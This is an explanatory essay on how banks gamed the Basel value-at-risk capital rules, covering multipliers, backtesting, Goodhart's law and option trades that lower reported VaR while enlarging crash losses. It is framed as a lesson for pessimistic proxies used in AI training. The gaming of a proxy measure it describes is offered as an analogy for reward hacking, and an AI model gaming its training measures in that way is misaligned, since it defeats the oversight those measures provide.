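# How banks gamed conservative risk measures under the Basel rules, and what follows for cautious proxies in AI

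## Bank capital, value-at-risk and the 1996 rule

The Basel rules are international standards that set how much of a large bank's funding must be capital, meaning money from its owners. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central bankers and bank supervisors, writes the standards, and member countries put them into their own law. The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries created the Committee in 1975. Since a 1996 amendment, banks with large trading businesses have been able to calculate part of their capital requirement with their own statistical models, using measures that the Committee set to err on the side of caution. A bank's own estimate of its risk therefore helps determine how much capital it must hold, which gives a bank that wants to hold less a reason to prefer a low estimate.

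Some methods for training AI systems also score behaviour with a deliberately pessimistic estimate, in the hope that any error will fall on the safe side. The bank rules offer about three decades of experience with cautious measures under pressure, but the comparison is useful only to readers who first understand how the rules worked in banking.

### Capital and the capital ratio

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. The bank can lend this money out and need not hold it as cash. A bank might have $1,000 million in assets, funded by $946 million from depositors and other lenders and $54 million from shareholders. If $30 million of its loans become worthless, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If $60 million become worthless, the shareholders lose their entire $54 million and the lenders lose the other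 $6 million.

The crudest measure of this bank's safety is its capital divided by its total assets, which is 5.4%. The Basel ratio instead divides capital by risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that represents the riskiness of its class, and adds up the results. The weights below come from the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the agreement usually known as the 1988 accord or Basel I. The amounts are invented.

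| Asset | Amount ($m) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 240 | 50% | 120 |
| Loans to companies | 460 | 100% | 460 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 |

A bank with $54 million of capital and $600 million of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 9%. The Committee set the minimum at 8%, to take full effect at the end of 1992, so this bank needs $48 million and has $6 million to spare. At least half of the required capital had to be core capital, meaning shares and disclosed reserves such as retained profits. The rest could include weaker forms of capital, such as long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other borrowings.

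If the managers want a ratio of 10%, they can raise another $6 million from shareholders, which gives 60 over 600, or leave capital alone and shrink the denominator to $540 million. They can shrink it by replacing $60 million of company loans with government bonds, which makes the bank safer if the weights are roughly right. Once the bank's own model supplies the weights, they can instead lower the estimated average weight on company loans from 100% to 87%. This also raises the ratio to 10%, but the loans are exactly as risky as before.

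A bank that finds capital costly has a reason to shrink the denominator. With a yearly profit of $6 million, the owners of this bank earn 11% on capital of $54 million and 12.5% on $48 million. Issuing new shares dilutes the existing owners, and the shares are hardest to sell on decent terms when the bank is already weak. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) builds on the idea that a lower measured risk is worth most to the bank with the least capital.

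### The fixed weights of 1988 and their coarseness

The Basle Committee weighted assets by risk because a plain ratio of capital to total assets penalises banks for holding safe, liquid assets, since a government bond requires as much capital as a loan to a speculative builder. Such a ratio also makes comparisons unfair between countries whose banks hold different kinds of assets, and is hard to apply to commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as guarantees. To keep the scheme simple, the Committee used only five weights, 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%, and conceded that there were "inevitably some broad-brush judgements" in assigning them.

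The risk weights were very coarse. All claims on private companies carried a weight of 100%, so a loan to the soundest manufacturer in the country needed as much capital as a loan to a firm close to failure. A bank could replace the safer loan with the riskier one, collect more interest, and report the same capital ratio. A loan to any bank in an OECD country carried a weight of 20%, whether the bank was strong or weak. The rules also set a sharp threshold for undrawn credit lines. A line with an original maturity of more than one year counted at half its value before weighting, and one of a year or less counted at zero, so a 366-day line needed capital but a 364-day line did not.

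The weights worked even worse for trading desks, because they addressed the wrong risk. The accord dealt with credit risk, the chance that a borrower fails to pay. A trader who holds a thirty-year government bond faces little credit risk but can lose a lot if interest rates rise, which cuts the bond's price. This is market risk, the risk of loss from movements in market prices. The Committee knew of the gap in 1988 and left it for further study. In the meantime, American banks had to hold capital of between 0 and 8% of the book value of the securities they owned for trading, according to *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997). Because the charge depended on book value, a trader could not lower it by hedging a position with an offsetting sale.

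The Committee proposed a standardised approach to market risk in April 1993, with charges fixed by the regulator. Banks replied that their own models already measured this risk daily and in finer detail, and asked to use those instead. In April 1995 the Committee agreed in principle. Hendricks and Hirtle, vice presidents of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expected internal models to bring required capital closer to each bank's true exposure than uniform regulatory measures could. This was a reasonable argument for the change, because the fixed weights already gave banks a reason to seek out assets that were riskier than their weights implied.

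### Value-at-risk

The models in question produced a number called value-at-risk, or VaR: the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. In symbols, if L is the loss over the period, the 99% VaR is the smallest number v for which

P(L > v) ≤ 1%.

Statisticians call such a number a quantile, here the 99th percentile of losses.

A trading desk with 1,000 days of results can find its one-day 99% value-at-risk (VaR) by sorting the days from worst to best. If the ten worst days each lost more than $10 million and the eleventh worst lost exactly $10 million, the VaR is $10 million. Traders could exploit the fact that this figure shows only where the worst 1% of days begins, not how large the losses on those days get.

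Counting past outcomes this way, with today's positions revalued at past price changes, is called historical simulation. Another common method assumes that gains and losses follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, for which the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. Under that assumption, a desk whose daily results have a standard deviation of $4.3 million also has a VaR of $10 million. A third method, Monte Carlo simulation, generates thousands of artificial market movements and revalues the portfolio under each. The methods can give different answers, and all of them depend on which data the bank uses and how closely it assumes different prices move together.

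### The 1996 market risk amendment

The Committee issued its Amendment to the Capital Accord in January 1996, and member countries were to apply it by the end of 1997. In the United States, banks could adopt the rule from January 1997 and had to comply from January 1998 (Federal Register, 1996). American supervisors applied it to banks with trading positions above $1 billion or 10% of total assets. There were few such banks, but they accounted for the great majority of the country's bank trading.

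Under the text of the Amendment that the BIS publishes (the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee's secretariat), a bank with an approved internal model had to compute VaR every day, at the 99% level, for a price shock equal to ten trading days of market movement. It had to use at least one year of past data. If it gave recent observations more weight than old ones, the weighted average age of the data still had to be at least six months. Banks were free to choose the type of model. They could also count on losses in one market being offset by gains in another, within a class such as equities and, if the supervisor was satisfied with the method, across classes. On each day the required capital was then

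the larger of (a) yesterday's VaR and (b) m × the average VaR of the preceding 60 business days,

where m is the multiplier, at least 3.

The Amendment allowed banks to scale a one-day VaR up to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, so the desk with a one-day VaR of $10 million has a ten-day VaR of about $31.6 million. If VaR has been steady for sixty days, required capital is three times that, or about $95 million. To include this charge in the ordinary capital ratio, the bank multiplies it by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and adds the result, about $1,185 million, to the risk-weighted assets in the ratio's denominator, which also include its loans.

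The average in (b) almost always sets the requirement, because yesterday's VaR would have to be more than three times the recent average for (a) to take over. The requirement therefore moves slowly. If the desk doubles its VaR overnight, the next day's required capital rises from about $95 million to about $96 million. A lasting reduction in reported VaR also feeds through gradually, over a quarter of a year.

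A separate charge covered specific risk, the risk that a single issuer's securities fall for reasons particular to that issuer. At first, banks had little evidence that their models captured it. By the April 1998 revision, a bank could model specific risk, but it had in effect to multiply that portion of its value-at-risk by 4 until it could show that it also measured the risk of defaults and sudden events.

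The Amendment set conditions on how a bank managed risk as well as how it calculated it. A bank needed a risk control unit independent of the traders, regular stress tests (simulations of extreme markets, such as the 1987 crash), and an independent review of the whole system. It also had to use the model's estimates in its daily operations, so estimates produced only for the regulator would not qualify.

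### The layers of caution

The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) described its choice of parameters as generally conservative, and three of them combined to raise the capital requirement. The 99% level bases the measure on a bad day instead of a typical one, the ten-day period assumes that the bank cannot sell or hedge its positions immediately, and the multiplier triples the result. For a desk with normally distributed results, the measure is 2.33 daily standard deviations at the 99% level, 7.4 over ten days and 22 after the multiplier.

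Each layer had critics. Banks objected that they could close most positions in far less than ten days. Hendricks and Hirtle answered that the long period was also meant to capture the risk in options, whose value can change disproportionately as price movements get larger, so a ten-day shock reveals risks that a one-day shock misses. Some saw the minimum of one year of data as meddling, since nobody had shown that longer samples forecast better. The Committee mostly wanted consistency. Short samples make VaR unstable, so two banks with the same positions would report different numbers, and a short sample from a long calm spell yields a very low VaR.

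The multiplier drew the most fire. Some banks told the Committee that their models were precise and needed no such factor. The Committee replied that a daily VaR was a starting point, which still had to become a cushion against losses that pile up over a long bad stretch, and it listed weaknesses that any model was likely to have:

- Market prices make extreme moves more often than the normal distribution implies ("fat tails").
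- Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, so that the past misleads.
- VaR uses positions at the end of the day and leaves out trading within it.
- No model captures exceptional events well.
- Banks value complex instruments, options above all, with simplifying assumptions.

Hendricks and Hirtle added an argument for the factor that holds even if a bank's model is perfect. A loss expected in one of every hundred ten-day periods occurs about once every four years, and the banking system would not be stable if banks used up their trading capital that often, perhaps all at once. Regulators could have demanded a 99.999% VaR instead, but such losses are too rare for anyone to have checked the estimate. Hendricks and Hirtle thought the blunt factor was more honest than a falsely precise estimate.

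These are reasons for a factor above 1, but not for 3 in particular. The Committee called 3 "appropriate and reasonable" in light of its other choices, and Hendricks and Hirtle say it was based on comparisons with banks' actual trading results and on the banks' stress tests. Chebyshev's inequality gives a similar figure, though the Committee did not base its explanation on it. The inequality implies that the 99th percentile of any symmetric distribution with a finite standard deviation is at most 7.07 standard deviations from the mean, and dividing 7.07 by the normal distribution's 2.33 gives 3.03. A factor of 3 is therefore roughly enough to cover the worst case for fat tails, provided that the bank has the standard deviation right. If the bank's standard deviation is too low, the same factor has to cover both that error and the fat tails.

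### Backtesting

The Committee did not take the banks' word for the models. It required backtesting, a comparison of each day's trading result with the VaR the bank had reported for that day. A day on which the loss is larger than the reported VaR is an exception. Once a quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the last twelve months, about 250 trading days. A correct 99% model should have two or three. The schedule in the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turns the count into a multiplier:

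| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 3.00 | 89.22% (for four) |
| 5 | yellow | 3.40 | 95.88% |
| 6 | yellow | 3.50 | 98.63% |
| 7 | yellow | 3.65 | 99.60% |
| 8 | yellow | 3.75 | 99.89% |
| 9 | yellow | 3.85 | 99.97% |
| 10 or more | red | 4.00 | 99.99% (for ten) |

The percentages are binomial probabilities that treat each day as an independent draw with a 1% chance of an exception. The step at five exceptions corrects for a model that covers only 98% of days, as five exceptions in 250 days suggest. Under a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so multiplying 3 by 1.14, which gives roughly 3.4, brings capital back to where an accurate model would have put it. The Committee took fat tails into account when it chose the remaining steps. The step at the fifth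 exception is the largest and also brings closer attention from the supervisor, so a bank with four exceptions has the most to lose from one more.

The backtest uses one-day VaR, although the capital charge uses ten-day VaR. A trading desk changes its positions so much over ten days that comparing ten-day VaR with actual results would mean little. A year also contains only about 26 separate ten-day periods, far too few for a useful test.

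Even with 250 observations the test is weak, as the Committee openly acknowledged. An accurate model lands in the yellow or red zone by chance in 10.8% of years. A model that covers only 97% of days, instead of 99%, stays in the green zone in 12.8% of years, even though its VaR is about a fifth too low if results are normally distributed. Under the same assumption, a model that covers 98% of days has a VaR some 12% too low and stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years. No threshold could have caught most bad models without also punishing many good ones, so the Committee used zones.

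In the yellow zone, the supervisor decided whether to raise the multiplier, and the bank had to show that its model was sound to avoid an increase. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic, with a narrow exemption for cases where a single sudden upheaval in markets caused many exceptions. The supervisor could also withdraw approval of the model. Trading records from later years can help show whether a surcharge of at most a third was enough to deter banks from understating their risk.

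The rule left some choice over which profit figure to compare with a bank's VaR. Actual daily profit includes customer fees, a steady income that can hide a trading loss. The Committee urged banks to develop an additional test using the hypothetical profit of a portfolio held unchanged overnight. American supervisors let banks use the profit figures they already had, arguing that the direction of the bias was unclear because fees reduce the number of exceptions and trading within the day increases it.

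Later rules kept the procedure. The 2014 edition of the American Code of Federal Regulations still ties the multiplier to the number of exceptions in the preceding 250 business days. The international standard on the BIS website, which took effect in January 2023, has moved from VaR to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst x% of cases, but the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still contains instructions for backtesting.

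### Goodhart's law

The economist Jón Daníelsson (2001) attacked the whole arrangement in *The Emperor has no Clothes*. He drew on Goodhart's law, which he credits to the economist Charles Goodhart and dates to 1974. In Daníelsson's wording, the law holds that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." He added a corollary: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

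In Daníelsson's account, a risk forecast changes what traders do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If many banks use similar models with similar limits, a jump in volatility makes them all sell the same assets at once, and prices then fall in a way that could not be predicted from data from calm periods. This can happen even if no bank cheats or wants a low risk figure. Daníelsson saw this mechanism in the Russian crisis of 1998.

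Goodhart's law also fits a narrower mechanism, in which the bank manipulates the measure itself. VaR was a measurable proxy for what supervisors cared about but could not observe, the bank's capacity for ruinous loss. While VaR was only an internal tool, a bank that understated it was mostly fooling itself. Once capital requirements depended on VaR, understating it saved the bank money, which gave banks a new reason to let VaR diverge from actual risk. The corollary is too sweeping, since VaR could get worse under this pressure and still be better than the fixed weights it replaced. We have to look at the record to see how much worse it got.

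The multiplier scales whatever VaR the bank reports, so understating VaR by a given percentage cuts required capital by the same percentage under any multiplier. If the desk in the example reports a VaR 20% below the true figure, its required capital falls from $95 million to $76 million. That is still 2.4 times the true ten-day VaR, so the bank keeps a cushion after a modest understatement. A higher multiplier widens this margin for error, but it also increases the reward for understating VaR. With a multiplier of 3, each $1 million cut from the reported average ten-day VaR saves $3 million of capital.

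### Error, optimisation and misreporting

A reported VaR can be too low for reasons that have little in common morally or legally, even when the numbers look identical.

Honest model error is the most common reason that a bank's exceptions differ from the number expected. Daníelsson tested off-the-shelf models on stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities through the 1990s. He divided the number of exceptions by the number expected, so a perfect model scores 1. The standard normal-distribution model scored from 0.37 to 2.18 overall, and from 0.91 to 1.46 on a single American share index. He regarded single assets like these as an easy case, though a good specialist could have done better. Still, a bank could have twice the expected exceptions without anyone being at fault.

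Lawful optimisation means using the discretion the rules allow to get a lower number. Suppose a bank's analysts try one, two and three years of data, all of which the rule permits, and the managers submit the one-year version because it gives the lowest VaR. They have broken no rule and told no lie. If the analysts had instead chosen one year because they believed recent data forecast best, and the same VaR later proved too low, that would have been an honest error. Optimisation also covers changes in the portfolio, such as trades that lower VaR without reducing the bank's actual risk.

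A bank misreports when it gives the supervisor a figure that it knows is false or that departs from the method the supervisor approved. For example, it might leave out positions, book losses at invented prices, or enter a volatility chosen to give the desired answer.

Gaming means lowering measured risk without a matching fall in actual risk. It includes misreporting and much optimisation, but not honest errors or cases where a bank actually sells its risky loans and buys government bonds.

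From outside a bank, it is hard to tell whether a low VaR reflects a mistake, permitted discretion or falsehood. The Committee gave supervisors a list of seven explanations for an exception, including an overseas office whose positions reach the model wrongly, a model with too little detail, chance, and a change of position during the day. The list does not include a decision to report low. Begley and colleagues looked for such decisions in the timing of exceptions. An accurate 99% VaR should have an exception on one day in a hundred, whatever the bank's capital or the riskiness of its positions, so simple mistakes are a poor explanation if exceptions bunch in the quarters just after a bank has lost capital. A crisis can also reduce a bank's capital and make its model inaccurate in the same months, and they designed further tests to address this objection. Their term "under-reporting" covers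 the use of permitted discretion as well as falsehood. Timing can distinguish accidental from intentional under-reporting, but showing whether intentional under-reporting broke the rules requires evidence from inside the bank, such as its emails, model approvals and traders' marks.

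## 1999 to 2006: how a loss quantile can be met while larger losses grow

Because VaR shows only where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, a bank can choose positions that make the loss at that point smaller and the losses beyond it larger. A supervisor who recalculated the reported figure would find it correct. In the years before the 2008 crisis, several economists worked out how this could happen. Daníelsson circulated the first version of his critique in June 2000, and the published paper won a prize for the best article in the *Journal of Banking and Finance* in 2002.

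### A diversified portfolio with a higher VaR

VaR can rise when a bank spreads its money over many borrowers, even though doing so normally makes a lender safer. Daníelsson gives an example, which he credits to the mathematician Marco Avellaneda. There are 100 bonds, each with a face value of $100. Each bond has a 1% chance of defaulting, which costs the holder $100, and otherwise earns $2. Defaults are independent. One bank buys one of each bond, and another buys 100 units of a single bond. Both have an expected profit of $98.

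The first bank earns $200, minus $102 for each default:

| Defaults | Result ($) | Probability | Chance of more defaults than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +200 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 1 | +98 | 37.0% | 26.4% |
| 2 | −4 | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 3 | −106 | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −208 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The chance of more than two defaults is 7.9%, above the 5% threshold, and the chance of more than three is 1.8%, so the first bank's 95% VaR is the loss from three defaults, $106. The second bank gains $200 with a probability of 99% and loses $10,000 with a probability of 1%. Since 1% is less than 5%, its 95% VaR shows a gain of $200 instead of a loss. A bank that chose the portfolio with the lower VaR would put all its money into one bond.

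The Basel rule used 99%. At that level, the concentrated portfolio, which holds a single bond, still shows no loss if the default chance is exactly 1%, but any increase in that chance would raise its VaR to $10,000. The example therefore needs a default chance below 1%. At 0.9%, the concentrated portfolio again shows no loss, and the spread portfolio has a VaR of $208.

*Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example at the 99% level that looks more like a trading book. Two assets have normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1, but each also has a 0.9% chance of an extra loss of 10. One unit of either asset has a VaR of 3.1, because the extra loss falls almost entirely within the worst 1% of cases, which a 99% VaR excludes. Two units of the same asset have a VaR of 6.2. One unit of each has a VaR of 9.8, because the chance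 that at least one suffers the extra loss is about 1.8%, above the 1% cutoff.

A risk measure is subadditive if the measured risk of a combined portfolio is never greater than the sum of the measured risks of its parts. VaR is not subadditive, an objection Artzner and colleagues raised in 1999. A bank therefore can't safely assume that its overall VaR is at most the sum of its desks' VaRs.

### Lowering VaR with options

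The bond example depends on finding an asset that rarely fails, but options let a bank choose where its losses fall. A put option pays its holder the amount by which a price drops below an agreed level, the strike. The seller collects a fee, the premium, and owes that amount if the price drops below the strike.

Daníelsson describes a bank that finds its VaR too high. The bank buys an option with a strike near the VaR it wants and sells another with a strike near its present VaR. He says this lowers its expected profit and increases its downside risk. In his text, the bank sells a call, an option that pays when prices rise. Selling a call would limit the bank's gains without deepening its losses in a crash, whereas selling several puts produces the result he describes. The example below uses puts and shows a desk's invented results over ten trading days, in millions of dollars.

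| Market | Chance | Result before | One put bought | Two puts sold | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Slump | 2.2% | −10 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Crash | 0.8% | −30 | +24 | −40 | −46 |

At the start, the desk has a 0.8% chance of losing more than $10 million, so its 99% VaR is $10 million. If VaR is steady over time and the multiplier is 3, the desk needs $30 million of capital.

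The desk buys a put for $0.30 million that pays whatever its original position loses beyond $6 million. It then sells two puts for $0.15 million each, so the premiums cancel out. Each put it sells pays the buyer whatever the original position loses beyond $10 million.

The desk now loses $6 million in a slump, and it loses more only in a crash. Its VaR is therefore $6 million and its required capital is $18 million. Its loss in a crash has risen from $30 million to $46 million. Before the trade, the required capital would have just covered the loss in a crash, but now it covers less than half of it.

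Expected profit falls from $0.51 million to $0.47 million, because the desk pays $0.30 million for a put with an expected payout of $0.28 million and sells puts for $0.15 million each that have an expected payout of $0.16 million each. This part of Daníelsson's account depends on option prices. If buyers will pay well above the expected payout for protection against a crash, the trade can raise expected profit as well as lower VaR.

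Backtesting would not catch this trade, because exceptions become no more frequent. The chance of a loss larger than VaR is 0.8% both before and after it. The stress tests that the 1996 rule required should reveal the sold puts, but the capital formula used only VaR and the multiplier. Daníelsson considered the bank within its rights, so the trade counts as gaming without misreporting.

A bank can also use options to lower VaR honestly. Ahn, Boudoukh and colleagues (1999), in *Optimal Risk Management Using Options*, worked out how an institution with a given exposure should hedge it if the aim is to minimise VaR. The best hedge uses a single option, and its strike does not depend on how much the institution is willing to spend. To see why, let S be the asset's price at the 99th percentile of losses, K the strike and P(K) the price of the put. Each dollar spent buys 1/P(K) puts, and each put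 pays K − S at that percentile. The institution should therefore pick the strike with the largest

(K − S) / P(K),

and the size of the budget does not enter. An earlier version, Ahn, Boudoukh and colleagues (1997), found that choosing the wrong strike was costly enough to matter economically.

Buying puts in this way protects the bank, since the puts also pay in a crash. But under the same formula, the bank has no reason to buy a put with a strike below S, however cheap, because such a put pays only in the worst 1% of cases and cannot lower the 99% VaR. Selling that put leaves VaR no higher, and the bank can spend the premium on a put that lowers it.

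### Why a VaR limit can leave the worst losses uninsured

In Daníelsson's example the bank sets out to manipulate its VaR. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), showed that an investor with no such intention may also end up with larger losses in the worst cases, simply by making the best of a VaR limit. Their investor dislikes risk, cares about wealth at a fixed future date, and can buy insurance against any market outcome. If W is final wealth and F is a floor, the limit requires

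P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 1%, the investor may finish below the floor by any amount in 1% of cases. With α = 0, the investor must always finish at or above the floor, a policy called portfolio insurance.

The result depends on what insurance costs. A promise of $1 in a crash costs more, relative to its probability, than a promise of $1 in a mild slump, because money is scarcer in a crash. The VaR limit lets the investor leave outcomes with a total probability of α uninsured. The investor saves the most by leaving the worst outcomes uninsured, because they are the most expensive to insure. Basak and Shapiro found that this choice does not depend on how rich or cautious the investor is.

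Suppose an investor faces a 4% chance of a slump that would leave it with $80 million and a 1% chance of a crash that would leave it with $60 million. Otherwise it would finish with well over $90 million. The limit requires at least $90 million with a probability of 99%. A dollar of cover costs 5 cents for the slump (1.25 times the expected payout) and 3 cents for the crash (3 times). The investor can meet the limit by spending $0.5 million to cover its $10 million shortfall in the slump and leaving the crash uninsured. If it spreads this cost evenly over all the other outcomes, it would finish a crash with about $59.5 million, compared with $60 million if there were no limit.

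The harm is also small in the full model. In the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, with a floor at 90% of initial wealth, the VaR-limited investor's losses in the worst states were 1 to 10% larger than those of an investor with no limit. The larger figures in their article come from a comparison with an investor whose expected loss is capped; the VaR-limited investor often lost 2 to 10 times as much. Most of this gap comes from the cap reducing losses in the worst states, rather than from the VaR limit increasing them.

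The investor's trading along the way may be a greater concern. When markets have fallen far enough that the VaR-limited investor could finish either at the floor or well below it, it holds more shares than an investor with no limit would, gambling on a recovery that would bring it back to the floor.

These results depend on Basak and Shapiro's assumption that prices change continuously. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden jumps and found that the investor moves towards portfolio insurance, which eases the problem. They also found that an investor who underestimates the risk of jumps exceeds the VaR limit.

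### What a uniform multiplier changes

The multiplier applies to a bank's entire VaR, so it does not affect which positions earn the most for the capital they use.

VaR is proportional to the size of a position, as Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re-Examined*, note, so doubling a position doubles its VaR. If position A has an expected profit of a and a VaR of v, its return on required capital is a/(mv), where m is the multiplier. For position B, with an expected profit of b and a VaR of w, the return is b/(mw). The ratio of the two returns is

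(a/mv) / (b/mw) = aw / bv,

and m has cancelled out. Whichever position earned more per dollar of capital with a multiplier of 1 still does with a multiplier of 3.

Suppose a bank has $90 million of capital for trading and can hold as many copies of the desk's position from the option example as that capital allows, either all without the options or all with them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

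| Multiplier | Copies without options | Expected profit | Loss in a crash | Copies with options | Expected profit | Loss in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.59 | 270 | 15 | 7.05 | 690 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.53 | 90 | 5 | 2.35 | 230 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.15 | 67.5 | 3.75 | 1.76 | 172.5 |

Raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 cuts the loss in a crash by two thirds. But the version with options still earns 54% more on the same capital, so a bank that wants the highest return picks it and stands to lose $230 million instead of $90 million.

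A higher multiplier can even lead a bank to choose the options. Suppose the bank has spare capital and puts the cost of capital at 10% a year, or 0.4% per ten-day period. The option trade reduces expected profit by $40,000 and VaR by $4 million. With a multiplier of 1, it frees $4 million of capital, which saves $16,000 per period, less than the lost profit. With a multiplier of 3, it frees $12 million and saves $48,000, which more than covers the loss.

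The multiplier works better against unintentional errors. Daníelsson called the figure of 3 arbitrary and complained that the square-root rule for converting one-day VaR to ten-day VaR rests on assumptions that market data violate. In his view, if one-day VaR is $1 million, a ten-day VaR of $1.5 million or $6 million is as plausible as the $3.2 million that the rule gives. Tripling the rule's result gives about $9.5 million, which is enough even if the true figure is $6 million. The multiplier doesn't help with the concentrated bond portfolio, because three or four times a VaR of zero is still zero.

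The charge has to depend on the size of the losses beyond VaR to change the ranking. Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, does depend on it. In the option example, it rises from $26 million to $38 million when the desk adds the options.

### Shared models and endogenous risk

Daníelsson's corollary to Goodhart's law also covers a failure without manipulation, in which banks with similar models all sell at once. In 2003, he and the economist Hyun Song Shin called this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create through their own behaviour (Daníelsson, *The myth of the riskometer*, reprinted by Naked Capitalism, 2009).

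According to Daníelsson, the volatility of some assets jumped from 16 to 40 in the Russian crisis of 1998. Under a normal-distribution model, VaR rises in proportion to volatility, so a desk already at its VaR limit would have had to sell 60% of its position to stay within it. One desk can do this without much effect on prices, but when most desks sell together, prices fall, measured volatility rises again, and the desks have to sell more to stay within their limits. The 60-day average in the 1996 formula slows the effect on required capital, but a bank's internal limits may use the latest VaR.

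Banks can get into this spiral without any regulation. Daníelsson also cites the stock market crash of 1987, when many institutions practised portfolio insurance by selling futures as prices fell. This worked in calm markets, but in the crash they all tried to make the same trades, and the futures markets stopped functioning properly. He therefore argued that the Basel rule could make a natural tendency worse by pushing banks towards similar behaviour. He cited theoretical work with Jean-Pierre Zigrand in which unregulated institutions such as hedge funds are essential for preventing a systemic crisis, and he argued that regulators had yet to show that their rules did not deepen crises.

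Other models disagree on how VaR limits affect the volatility of share prices. Basak and Shapiro found that VaR-limited investors make prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, built on the same model and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, found that VaR rules can lead banks to take more risk when volatility is high, but could either raise or lower the volatility of share prices. The case for endogenous risk is strongest where institutions use similar models and limits, and whether they do is an empirical question.

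### The case for VaR

One defence of VaR is that its faults shrink at more extreme percentiles. Daníelsson himself cites results showing that VaR and expected shortfall rank risky projects in the same order far enough into the tail, if every risk-averse investor would agree on which project is better. He leaves open whether the 99% level is far enough.

In the examples above, the 99% quantile is not far enough into the tail to show the added risk, but the 99.5% quantile would be. At 99.5%, the desk's VaR is $30 million without the options and $46 million with them, so VaR correctly shows the position with options as riskier. In Avellaneda's example, the 99.5% VaR is $10,000 for the concentrated portfolio and $208 for the spread one. The higher quantile helps only as long as banks keep the same positions. If the regulator moved to 99.5%, a bank could sell puts that pay out in just 0.4% of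 cases, and its VaR would again omit the largest losses.

Daníelsson also helped to narrow the criticism about diversification. Danielsson and colleagues proved in 2005 that VaR is subadditive deep in the tail for a wide class of assets with fat tails. In this class, the chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. A smaller index means a fatter tail. For two independent assets with the same index, and a small probability p, the approximate values are

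- VaR of one asset: p^(−1/α)
- sum of the two separate VaRs: 2 × p^(−1/α)
- VaR of the two held together: 2^(1/α) × p^(−1/α).

Diversification lowers VaR if the tail index α is greater than 1, because 2^(1/α) is then less than 2. Most financial assets have an index between 3 and 5. With an index of 3, two assets held together have a VaR 1.26 times that of one, rather than twice. In simulations at the 95% and 99% levels, Danielsson and colleagues found almost no cases where the combined VaR exceeded the sum of the separate VaRs, unless the tails were so fat that the average loss was undefined.

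They listed the exceptions: currencies with a pegged exchange rate that occasionally collapses, short-term risky bonds that either pay steadily or default, and options built for the purpose. They thought such cases rare and easy to identify. This is a good answer for a bank that chose its portfolio for other reasons, but it is less reassuring for a bank trying to lower its VaR, because that bank would look for these assets. The 2012 paper adds that a VaR taken directly from a small sample of past returns can violate subadditivity even when the true VaR does not, because it rests on a handful of extreme observations.

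Cuoco and Liu (2006) reached the most favourable verdict on the regulation as a whole in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*. They modelled a bank that chooses both its investments and the VaR it reports, knowing that its capital requirement depends on the report and that backtesting follows. They concluded that such requirements can be very effective at limiting portfolio risk and getting the bank to reveal it. Their model is closer to the 1996 rule than Basak and Shapiro's, in which the investor faces a fixed limit on VaR and no capital charge. But the result shows only that the rule can work in a model where the bank responds optimally, not that it worked in practice.

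In *Optimal Value-at-Risk Disclosure*, Seixas and Barbosa (2019) later disputed the part about honest reporting. They calculated the strategy that minimises a bank's capital charges under the Basel rules and found that always reporting the true VaR is not optimal. The best strategy reduced required capital by an average of 4.32% in simulations and 7.22% for a test portfolio based on the S&P 500 share index. A 7.22% reduction would lower a charge of three times VaR to about 2.8 times VaR, so strategic reporting of this kind would use up only a small part of the cushion.

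## 1998 to 2013: how accurate reported trading risk was

The first economists to compare reported VaR with banks' trading results found that most banks had overstated their risk. A bank that reports twice its true VaR must hold about twice as much capital against its trading risk, so overstating it seemed to cost these banks money. The finding was also hard to reconcile with the prediction that banks would use their models to reduce the capital they had to hold.

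### Banks that overstated their risk

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses daily profits and VaR figures from six large American banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. On average, the banks' losses exceeded VaR on less than 0.5% of days, instead of the expected 1%, and one bank had no such losses in 573 days. At four of the six, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days.

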